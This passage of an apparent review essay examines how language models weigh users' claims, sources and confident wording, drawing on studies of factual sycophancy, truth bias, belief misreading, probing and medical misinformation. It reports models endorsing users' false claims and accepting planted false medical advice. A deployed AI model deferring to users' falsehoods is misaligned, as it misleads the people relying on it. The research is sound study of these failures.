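Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) take this side in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They judge an update *ex ante*, by the support available when the model answers, because judging it by the outcome would hold the model responsible for information it could not have used. They study factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim because the user seems to believe it, though it would otherwise reject the claim. On their account, the model errs by giving the user's assertion more weight than it deserves as evidence,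 which it could also do when the user is right.

### Bayes' rule as the ideal

To say how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, people who hold this view usually turn to Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, and $P(E \mid H)$ and $P(E \mid \neg H)$ are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

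Suppose a model has to choose between 46 and 64 as the number of pupils per teacher in some country in 1984. It guesses 46 with 60% confidence, and by luck this is right. It then learns that an almanac, which is correct 95% of the time, gives 64. The probability that 46 is correct falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.4} \approx 0.07$$

The model should switch to 64, even though that answer is wrong. If it had been 99% sure of 46, for instance because it had learned the figure from many documents, the same calculation would leave it about 84% sure, and it should keep its answer. Correct defence counts switching as a failure in both cases, although switching would be a mistake only for the confident model.

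Shapira and colleagues point out that in an ordinary conversation we usually don't know a model's initial confidence or how informative a source is, so they treat Bayes' rule as a reference point and don't assume that models follow it. They also decline to give a general rule for how far a model should revise its answers, since this depends on what we want the system to do and how much is at stake.

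One way around the problem is to tell the model how reliable its source is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave the model an answer from a fictional second language model and said how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. Because the adviser was fictional, the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what its confidence should be after the advice.

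With only two options, the ideal policy is for the model to switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. The table compares this policy with the behaviour of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, when it could not see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal: switch if confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time if confidence was below |
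|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should change nothing. But Gemma usually switched answers unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, and supporting advice by 1.10 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight.

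When Gemma was shown its first answer, it changed that answer in 39% of the trials with opposing advice, down from 85% when the answer was hidden. Its final confidence was slightly higher than it should have been. After allowing for the boost in confidence from seeing its own answer, the researchers found that Gemma still gave the advice about twice its proper weight. These two errors partly cancelled out, so a test based only on the final answers could easily have made Gemma's judgement look good.

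These results weaken the argument that models are merely responding sensibly to evidence. Kumaran and colleagues did not count advice as bad for being false, and Gemma still did badly when judged on how sensibly it responded to the evidence. But the experiment is artificial in one important way, because real websites don't state their accuracy.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for that information by asking a model for all the quantities in Bayes' rule, including its own estimate of the final probability, and checking whether they are consistent. Suppose a model gives an action a 30% chance of being culturally acceptable, and estimates that a piece of evidence would turn up 80% of the time if the action is acceptable and 20% of the time if it isn't. After seeing that evidence, the model should put the probability at about 63%, so an answer of 90% would be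 an over-reaction given its own estimates. Across the models tested by direct questioning, the typical error (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B.

This method suits moral and cultural questions, where there may be no agreed answer to score against, but it tests only whether a model is consistent with itself. Atwell and colleagues present consistency as a standard of coherence, and a coherent model may still have no truth discernment. For example, a model that treats a hoax website as infallible could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and accept every hoax the site publishes.

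### Two replies in favour of the truth

Defenders of truth discernment can accept that models should be judged only by how they respond to the evidence they have, and still object that the argument leaves out most of that evidence. Training also gives a model evidence, often better than a single website provides. If a model has seen thousands of documents that mention Africa's 54 countries, it has strong reason to reject a claim that there are 162, even from a respected newspaper.

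Models do make some use of this knowledge. *ClashEval* found that they adopted a document's figure less often the further it was from their own answer, and more often when they were less sure of that answer. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitated adults, GPT-4o first answered 20 mg, while the reference figure was 30 mg. The model kept its answer when the researchers changed the document's figure to 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it adopted a false figure of 45 mg.

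This reply works best for subjects that a model knows well. If the model's first answer is badly wrong, the true figure may look implausible and a false one may look about right. A model relying on stored knowledge can also miss a large error, since the 45 mg dose is believable but 50% higher than the correct maximum. The false claims in Learn2Discern are cruder, so a model that knows the subject should be able to reject them. It is much less clear that any model could reject a false answer to a question like Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984.

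The other reply is that the result affects users, however good the reasoning was. A patient who takes too much olanzapine is no safer because the chatbot found the dose in a credible document. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how often its answers are wrong, which a measure based on evidence doesn't show. But if the search software keeps supplying convincing falsehoods, better sources might help more than making the model less likely to accept claims. Training a model to keep its answer whenever it is right could also teach it to ignore corrections, because it can't identify which of its answers are right.

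The two standards mostly agree in the almanac example. Suppose the model guesses right on 60 of 100 questions like the one about pupils and teachers. If it always switches when the almanac disagrees, it will on average lose 3 of its 60 correct answers and fix 38 of its 40 mistakes, for a total of 95 correct answers. Over many questions, the policy that makes the best use of the evidence also gives users the most correct answers. The standards conflict only in the three cases where the model gives up a correct answer, which are the only cases that correct defence would count.

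Judging a model by outcomes is therefore fair if we score its policy over many cases and the sources in the test are about as reliable as they appear. Learn2Discern meets the first condition but not the second, because its respected newspapers are wrong four times out of five. The medical test MedMisBench has a similar problem when it supplies only false claims. A model is still at fault if it drops a correct answer it otherwise gives reliably, but these problems make a poor score harder to interpret when the model's original answer was only a guess.

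Work on human communication supports a similar compromise. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, note that people depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. They argue that humans have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which means checking a claim and its source before accepting it, and that these mechanisms keep communication worthwhile despite the risk. Vigilance is a way of handling evidence, but people have reason to use it because it leaves them better off overall, and it can fail in a particular case without being a bad policy. Shapira and colleagues apply the idea to language models and describe factual sycophancy as a lapse in epistemic vigilance.

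### What users say they want

Ashkinaze and colleagues defend their standard partly with a survey of 299 Americans who had used a chatbot, using quotas to match the population by age and sex. Participants read a short explanation of web search and knowledge conflicts and had to pass a comprehension check. They then rated three principles on a nine-point scale, where 5 was neutral and 9 meant strong agreement.

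| Principle | Average agreement | Share above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Update more when a claim brings the answer closer to the truth | 7.90 | 93% |
| Update more for more reliable sources | 8.09 | 96% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 7.62 | 84% |

The figures for reliable sources come only from the 144 people in the second of two waves, because the researchers had found an inconsistency in the first wave's example. Small differences between the principles probably mean little, because agreement with keeping correct answers rose from 7.33 to 7.94 between the waves even though the researchers had corrected the example for a different principle. Participants also said they would trust and use a chatbot less if they learned that it broke the truth principle. Both ratings averaged 7.32 on a scale where 9 was the largest decrease.

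The survey gives a good reason to measure truth discernment, since it shows that users care whether a chatbot's answers are correct. But it can't show that the standard is a fair test of a model's judgement. The examples about African countries and New York counties gave participants the right answer before asking them to rate the principles, so they had little reason to prefer the worse source. A chatbot has to choose without being told the answer, and the survey didn't ask participants what it should do when it is unsure.

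The participants were at least as keen on trusting reliable sources, which is a principle about evidence. The two principles can conflict, as when a reliable almanac contradicts a lucky guess, but none of the three examples included such a conflict, so we don't know which principle users would give up. Their stated intentions are also a weak guide to what they would do, because the questions asked them to imagine learning that a chatbot had broken the principle, and most people who get a wrong answer aren't warned.

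## Failures that resemble low truth discernment

A model that is good at telling true claims from false ones can still endorse a falsehood, and it can fail a test built on false statements even when it judges every one of them correctly. Four such failures are easy to confuse with low truth discernment. Hallucination is easier to distinguish because discernment concerns claims that someone else supplies. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses "hallucination" for a wrong answer that the model generates itself, such as "London" when asked for the capital of France.

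### Truth bias

Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested it with 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest and half deceptive. Eight models judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgments. One prompt was neutral, one warned that the text might be deceptive, and one said that half of the reviews were deceptive. They measured truth bias as the share of reviews that a model called truthful, so anything above 50% is too high.

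Six of the models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model (one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers) and an ordinary model from the same company. On average, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews truthful, while the ordinary models called 71% truthful. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truth-biased than ordinary models but more truth-biased than people.

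I think both parts of that conclusion deserve less weight than they get in the paper. DeepSeek's pair showed the opposite pattern, with its reasoning model R1 far more truth-biased than V3. R1 also accounts for the high average, since the other two reasoning models together called almost exactly half of the reviews truthful. The paper reports no human figure for these reviews.

The published results also let us work out sensitivity ($d'$) and threshold ($c$), the two signal-detection scores that separated Anna from Ben. These are averages over the three prompts:

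| Model | Called truthful | Honest reviews accepted | Fake reviews accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 98% | 84% | 1.07 | −1.52 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54.5% | 74% | 35% | 1.03 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.8% | 76% | 58% | 0.49 | −0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 44.8% | 59% | 31% | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.3% | 58% | 53% | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 78.7% | 85% | 72% | 0.47 | −0.82 |

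GPT-4.1 accepted more than twice as many fake reviews as o3, yet the two models separated honest reviews from fake ones about equally well. (GPT-4.1's $d'$ is imprecise because the model accepted nearly every honest review.) They differ almost entirely in their threshold for accepting a review. V3, by contrast, shows hardly any truth bias but could barely tell honest reviews from fake ones, accepting both at nearly the same rate.

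Warning a model that many reviews are fake should change its threshold for calling a review fake, and in one case it did. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not part of a pair, caught only 7% of the fake reviews under the neutral prompt but 32% when the prompt said that half of the reviews were fake.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found that truth bias in GPT-4o and Llama 3 also varied a great deal between datasets, so the percentages above mostly apply to hotel reviews. Hotel reviews are unusual because a model can't check them against what it learned in training, as it could a claim about the number of African countries. It has no record of whether a particular guest enjoyed the breakfast. In the same study, models given truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, generally called more messages truthful.

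### Following what sounds true

A model might also judge whether claims are true by how plausible they sound. On most tests this would look like discernment, because false statements tend to sound false. To detect it, researchers need true statements that sound false and false statements that sound true.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a test, Truthy Answer, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. The prompt begins with worked examples in which plausibility and truth agree, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then has to label a statement in which they conflict, either a surprising truth (a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there) or a common misconception (frogs are reptiles). The worked examples fit the rules "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true" equally well, so the model's answers show which rule it picked up.

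Wen and colleagues ran this test on two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, using versions saved at many points in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The models moved back and forth between plausibility and truth, even late in training, rather than making the steady shift toward truth that one would expect.

The changes could be abrupt. In a companion test, the example sums have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to solve a new sum instead of continuing the count. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pre-training. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the most recent training data can determine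 which one it uses. Larger models followed the shallow pattern less often, but still did so sometimes.

The study used unfinished models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, so it doesn't measure how often a finished chatbot confuses plausibility with truth. It does show that a model can have the ability to tell the two apart and lose it shortly afterwards.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why training leaves plausible falsehoods in place, based on small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied the frequencies in its data would assign the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment assigned the correct solution 59.0%. When all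 the errors of a given type followed one consistent false rule, it assigned the correct solution 48.8%, showing no preference for it.

A popular misconception is probably more like a consistent rule than a random error, since many documents repeat the same mistake. But the comparison is loose, because the models were tiny by current standards and did learn the truth rather than one consistent false rule of a different design.

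A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound would score well on a benchmark whose false claims are crude, but would do worse than chance on surprising truths. Relying on plausibility may partly explain why models in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* objected less often to more plausible false documents.

### Misreading a stated belief

Suppose a user writes "I believe that Africa has 108 countries. Do I believe that Africa has 108 countries?" The right answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief, which the user has just stated. Models often get this wrong, mainly when the belief is false, so the error can look like a problem with misinformation.

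The test comes from KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief in the Machine*. It takes 1,000 statements, half factual and half false, and asks whether a statement is true, whether the user believes it, or whether a third person does. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary of the published results for 24 models, those released from GPT-4o onwards correctly judged 91.5% of the false statements when asked to verify them. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it in the first person. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

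The models corrected a false belief when nobody had asked them to. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reported the opposite, that they "failed to correct the false belief".

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause by giving ten open models the KaBLE question in 18 wordings and comparing their accuracy on factual and false claims. With "I believe", the models were 28 points more accurate on factual claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

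A model asked whether a user believes or doubts a false claim may check the claim instead of answering the question. It will then tend to answer "no" if the user believes the claim, which is wrong, and "yes" if the user doubts it, which happens to be right. This difference in accuracy is a useful clue that the model is making this mistake.

About 43% of the written reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled was mainly fact-checking. On false claims, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Instructions also changed the results, which suggests that the checking causes the errors. Across four wordings such as "I think" and "I am certain", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no added instruction, 37.2% when the prompt required fact-checking and 80.7% when it forbade it. The models could therefore do the task, but they often checked the fact instead.

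The researchers also made the models draw less on the wording of the claim as they wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at verifying the same claims fell from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

The effect of stated confidence is the clearest evidence that this failure is different from deference. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate, and usually above 90%, when users said they were between 0% and 80% confident. When users said they were "100% confident", accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false beliefs, depending on the model, but by less than 5 points on true beliefs. A deferential model would have gone along with a more confident user, but these models denied that the user was confident of a claim right after the user had professed complete confidence in it.

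Factual sycophancy, or going along with a user's false belief, is therefore nearly the opposite error. A model with excellent truth discernment could do badly on this part of KaBLE because it keeps fact-checking. Constant fact-checking may be a better fault than sycophancy in a chatbot that answers factual questions, but not in one that takes notes for a therapist. Nguyen and Salim warn that telling a model not to fact-check could suppress corrections that users need.

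### True statements that mislead

The failures so far all involve judging a single statement, but a reader can also draw a false conclusion from several true ones. For example, one report might mention that a police officer was at the scene when an attack began, and a later report might mention that the officer died. Neither report gives the order of the deaths, so a reader who concludes that the officer was the first victim could be wrong.

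Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied this in 14 models, using 1,090 rumours from six news events. The models saw selections of truthful posts, none of which established the rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time, often with high confidence. Taking a majority vote among several runs, or having another model review the same posts, still left acceptance above 50%. Hu and colleagues count accepting a rumour as an error if the posts don't support it, even if the rumour is true.

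A model could respond perfectly to every individual claim in a set of posts and still add a connection that none of the posts supplied. Checking the posts one by one can't prevent this, since each of them passes. A benchmark like Learn2Discern would not detect it either, because each trial contains only one claim.

Even text on an unrelated subject can change which statements a model accepts. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) asked five models to accept or reject statements about wind energy, with and without earlier material on other topics. The unrelated material raised acceptance of false statements in all five models, and by 14 points more than it raised acceptance of true ones. If the models already accepted most of the true statements, some of that difference might exist because acceptance of those statements had less room to rise. The added text contained no evidence about wind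 energy, so the increase for false statements can't be a response to evidence.

### Recognising a falsehood and resisting it

The KaBLE models correctly judged more than 90% of false statements when asked to verify them. Several experiments suggest that whether models resist a falsehood depends on whether the prompt presents it as a claim to check or as a fact.

The clearest comparison is in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), in which Davide and Collovà tested Minerva-7B, a small model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They took 25 facts and put a false version of each into prompts in five ways. When a prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for between one and four of the 25 facts. When a prompt asked about something else and only presupposed the falsehood, as a question about the weather in "London, the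 capital of France" would, the model accepted it for 18.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found that whether a model objects to unsupported information also depends on whether it can use that information. He added an invented premise to school arithmetic problems and asked for a total in dollars. When the premise in one problem was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42, without commenting on where the price came from. Four small and medium-sized models objected to usable premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often than to useless ones.

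It is often sensible for a model to work from a price the user has just stated, and Madiraju acknowledges that this interpretation is consistent with his results. The premises were invented, but nothing showed them to be false. Accepting a number is more worrying when it comes from a search result, because the user hasn't asked the model to assume it.

Commercial chatbots show something similar with news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave four models questions that contained a false premise. GPT-5 noticed that the premise was false 36% of the time and answered 19.0% of these questions correctly, which is close to chance. Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities, since a model could give the right answer without pointing out the error in the question.

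The question in Learn2Discern, "What do you think now?", falls between these two situations because it draws attention to the claim but doesn't ask the model to check it. The same models might well have scored higher if the researchers had asked whether the website was right, and lower if they had included the website's figure in a question about something else.

### What goes on inside the model

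A model that can recognise a falsehood and still repeats it may register the truth internally but answer with something else. Researchers test this idea with probes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from these activations whether a statement is true. If it works on new statements, the activations contain information related to truth.

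*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a growing body of work in which probes recover a basic notion of truth from models' internal activations, where truth means consistency with most of the training data. Adjusting this signal can push a model towards truthful answers, so the signal has some influence on the output, but the model's answers sometimes don't match it.

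Davide and Collovà argue that a probe can read a signal that doesn't control what the model writes. Their probe identified true statements with 77% accuracy, but erasing the direction it found restored none of the correct answers that the falsehood had displaced. Erasing the direction associated with the false word itself restored 11 out of 25, and erasing a random direction restored none. The false-word result is more convincing than the result for the probe's direction. There is little reason to expect that erasing a truth signal would restore a true answer, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about whether the model uses that signal.

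The context may also change the model's internal assessment itself. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that internal signals for factuality can shift a great deal during a conversation, and that the shifts seem to be larger in bigger models. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and tracked its reading after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that explicitly asking a model to assess correctness significantly changes the directions that probes find. That would fit with some models catching a falsehood only when told to look for one.

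However, a probe whose reading changes may never have been measuring truth. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on such cases may have learned to detect either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore warns that a reversed reading alone doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that probes may also respond to how likely or coherent a statement sounds. This would repeat, inside the model, the confusion between sounding true and being true that Truthy Answer tests for in the model's output.

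Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested common probes on 16 open models and found the probes unreliable, in some settings worse than asking the model directly. This is partly because most probes can only label a statement true or false. When the researchers included statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess, they found a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. For many models, a claim about Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984 may well belong in that third group. Such a model couldn't recognise the claim as false and could at most detect that it lacks the information to judge it.

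## Source, authority and confident wording in place of evidence

A model that can't judge a claim from its own knowledge could still consider who made it. Someone who doesn't know how many pupils an Angolan teacher had in 1984 would normally trust a respected newspaper's figure more than a hoax site's. Learn2Discern tests whether models show the same source discernment, which means updating more on claims from reliable sources than on claims from unreliable ones.

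### Reliable and popular news sites

Ashkinaze and colleagues took their reliability scores from Lin and colleagues, who had combined several well-known sets of website ratings into one scale. The benchmark has 132 news sites, with 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. Because reliability and popularity vary separately, the researchers could compare how much each affects a model.

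Neither a site's reliability nor its popularity had much effect on how much models updated. Across all models, update magnitude had a correlation of 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. For reliability, individual models ranged from 0.019 (Qwen2.5-14B) to 0.06 (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). The correlation was only 0.032 for GPT-5, which had the best truth discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness, since it affected them about twice as much as reliability did. But popularity still accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in the ranks of the updates, and reliability for about 0.1%.

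These correlations may make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because raw updates are much larger for some questions than for others. Moving 90% of the way towards a newspaper's claim about a bird's legs is a far smaller raw update than moving 10% of the way towards a hoax site's claim about a country's population.

Reliability propensity, the counterpart of truth propensity, avoids this problem by comparing a more reliable site with a less reliable one on the same question and factor. Every model scored 0.51 or 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. For a model that either adopts a claim completely or ignores it, 0.52 would mean adopting the more reliable site's claims only about 4 percentage points more often than the less reliable site's. So source discernment really was low in this experiment.

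### Knowing a site's reputation and using it

A model might fail this test because it lacks information about which sites are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. One of the benchmark's prompts helps separate these explanations by instructing the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to update more for more reliable sites.

The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the scores from Lin and colleagues, so they only partly matched the sites' reputations. Under this prompt, the models' updates had a correlation of 0.089 with the sites' actual scores and 0.46 with the models' own ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models misjudge sources and also fail to apply their own judgements fully, since 0.46 is well short of 1.

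The evidence for misjudgement is stronger than the evidence for incomplete application. Even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would score below 1, as the example of the bird and the hoax site shows. But the models saw the claim before they rated the site. A model that found a claim absurd might have rated the site low for that reason and then ignored the claim, which would raise the correlation even if the site's reputation played no part. The correlation of 0.46 could therefore be too low or too high.

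Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark's basic wording sounds like hearsay, since the user only reports what a website said and a model might reasonably doubt the report. They ran 2,000 trials on each of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. One version of the prompt stated that the model had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer, and another presented the claim as a retrieved snippet. The correlations with reliability stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, and none differed significantly from the basic version or from zero. This makes the hearsay explanation less likely, though the test covered only two small models and no actual search system.

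Models can take a source's reliability into account when the prompt states it, as Gemma did in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They seem to have more trouble when they have to recall the source's reputation themselves.

### False advice in hospital notes

Even if the name of a source has little effect, a claim might gain authority from its style. Omar, Sorin and colleagues studied medical misinformation in different styles of text in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, according to both *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, and a Lancet commentary reposted as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. (The press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.)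 The false claims appeared in three kinds of text:

- **Discharge notes** were real hospital documents to which two physicians had each time added one false recommendation.
- **Social media posts** were 140 examples of health misinformation, which physicians had picked from more than 760 posts on two forums.
- **Clinical vignettes** were 300 short invented cases that contained misleading claims.

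The basic prompt asked the model to identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information, and a model that failed to do so counted as accepting the false claim. Models accepted false claims in 31.7% of 158,000 basic prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag it.

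Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, said in the press release that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* goes further, treating the study as systematic documentation of "clinical language shielding", in which medical terminology makes a false claim seem credible.

The comparison between notes and posts doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the notes and posts contained different claims. Science-Based Medicine mistakenly reported that acceptance fell when the researchers phrased "the same false claims" in a casual style. The posts repeated common health rumours, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data probably included debunkings of many of them. The physicians invented the false advice in the notes, such as avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory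 tests. This advice was less familiar, often more believable, and mixed with genuine recommendations.

The vignettes also count against the explanation based on clinical language. They described medical cases, and physicians had checked them for realism, yet models accepted relatively few of their false claims. A better test would put the same false recommendation in both a discharge note and a forum post. It would also do this with true recommendations, because the reported acceptance rates are all for false claims and so can't show that correctness matters less than style.

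Differences between models suggest that knowledge mattered. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, according to Science-Based Medicine, while HCPLive gives 63.6% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. But knowledge can't be the only factor, since models with extra medical training did worse than general ones.

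### Experts, popularity and fear

Omar and colleagues also presented each false claim with ten kinds of fallacious argument. For example, they appealed to authority by writing in the prompt that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience endorsed the recommendation. Medical Brief reports the exact figures for authority and slippery-slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster.

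| Argument added to the false claim | Accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| Appeal to authority | 34.6% |
| Slippery slope | 33.9% |
| Appeal to popularity | 11.9% |

Citing a senior clinician received much of the press attention but raised acceptance by only 2.9 percentage points. Saying that everyone believed the claim lowered acceptance by 19.8 points. None of the other seven arguments significantly raised acceptance overall. Models may associate phrases such as "everyone says" with the many texts that discuss bad arguments, and so accept the claim less often.

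Even the small effect of authority might come from the wording of the question rather than from the clinician. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine gives, the basic prompt asks whether a recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether the model considers it correct. A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would therefore reject the claim in the first case and accept it in the second. The researchers used several wordings for each argument, so this may not apply to all of them.

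Bajaj and Tiganj found that models were more likely to accept claims from sources that described themselves as experts, even when the claims were wrong (cited in Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*).

### The same claim with more or less certainty

A senior clinician's endorsement adds authority as well as confidence. To test whether confidence alone affects models, researchers have to change only how certain the speaker sounds.

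In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used a similar design. They gave 17 models false or controversial claims in English, French and Spanish, including conspiracy theories and medical misconceptions. Each claim came in an unsure version ("Could it be true that..."), a confident one ("Many people seem to agree that...") and a very confident one ("I firmly believe that..."). Three other language models judged whether each answer rejected the claim or at least expressed uncertainty about it.

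More confident wording made ten of the 17 models significantly worse at this, by up to 15%. The other seven showed no significant effect, so deference to confidence was common but not universal in models of that time.

The three versions differ in more than confidence. "Could it be true that..." is a question that invites the model to check the claim, while "I firmly believe that..." is a statement about the user. The middle version adds an appeal to popularity. In controlled experiments, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026, *Ask don't tell*, cited in Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026, *SWAY*) found that models agreed with users much more when the users made statements than when they asked questions. Some of the effect in *Phare* could therefore come from the change from question to statement.

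Bhalla and Gligorić controlled the wording more carefully. They gave six models moral dilemmas from Reddit, pairs of answers to compare, and yes-or-no debate questions, and added a remark from the user that favoured one response or the other. The remark could express low certainty ("I think maybe"), medium certainty or high certainty ("I'm certain"). For a debate question, their score compares how often the model says "yes" when the user favours "yes" with how often it says "yes" when the user favours "no":

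$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user favours yes}) + \tau}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user favours no}) + \tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 60% of the questions in the first case and 30% in the second, its score is about 0.30. A model whose answers are unaffected by the remark scores zero.

Scores were mostly positive and generally rose with the user's certainty. On the moral dilemmas, for example, plain statements gave Mistral Large 3 a score of 0.54 at low certainty, 0.68 at medium and 0.70 at high. At low certainty, it chose the response about 3.5 times as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. At high certainty, the ratio was about 5. Most of the increase came between low and medium certainty, so dropping the "maybe" raised the score more than adding emphasis did. The same was true of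 Gemma 3 4B on the debate questions when the remark was phrased as an instruction (0.26, 0.77 and 0.86).

Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite on the debate questions, where users' confidence apparently made it more likely to disagree. When users expressed high certainty, its average score was −0.35, which means it said "yes" less than half as often when the user favoured "yes" as when the user favoured "no". Disagreeing with confident users would not necessarily improve its truth discernment, since the model would still be responding to their confidence.

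Mistral's highest score, 5.97, can only arise if the model never chose one of the responses when the user opposed it, because with 500 prompts even a single such choice would keep the score below 3. Averages that include such scores exaggerate the effect. More importantly, none of the questions had a correct answer, so Bhalla and Gligorić show that a user's certainty can sway a model's opinion, but not that it can make a model accept a falsehood it would otherwise reject.

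Stated confidence had only one sharp effect on false claims, which appeared at "100% confident" in the belief questions from Nguyen and Salim. It arose because models denied that the user held the belief, so it was not deference either.

### When a hedge protects a falsehood

Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Fact and Frequency* that models rejected false claims less often when the claims were hedged, the opposite of what would be expected if models simply deferred to confident claims. They began with 211 false statements about the climate and kept for each model those it had judged to be false, which left 181 for GPT-4o, 136 for Llama 3 and 110 for DeepSeek-V2. They then rewrote each statement in six uncertain forms, for instance as a possibility, as a question or as something people believe, and asked the models to judge the new versions.

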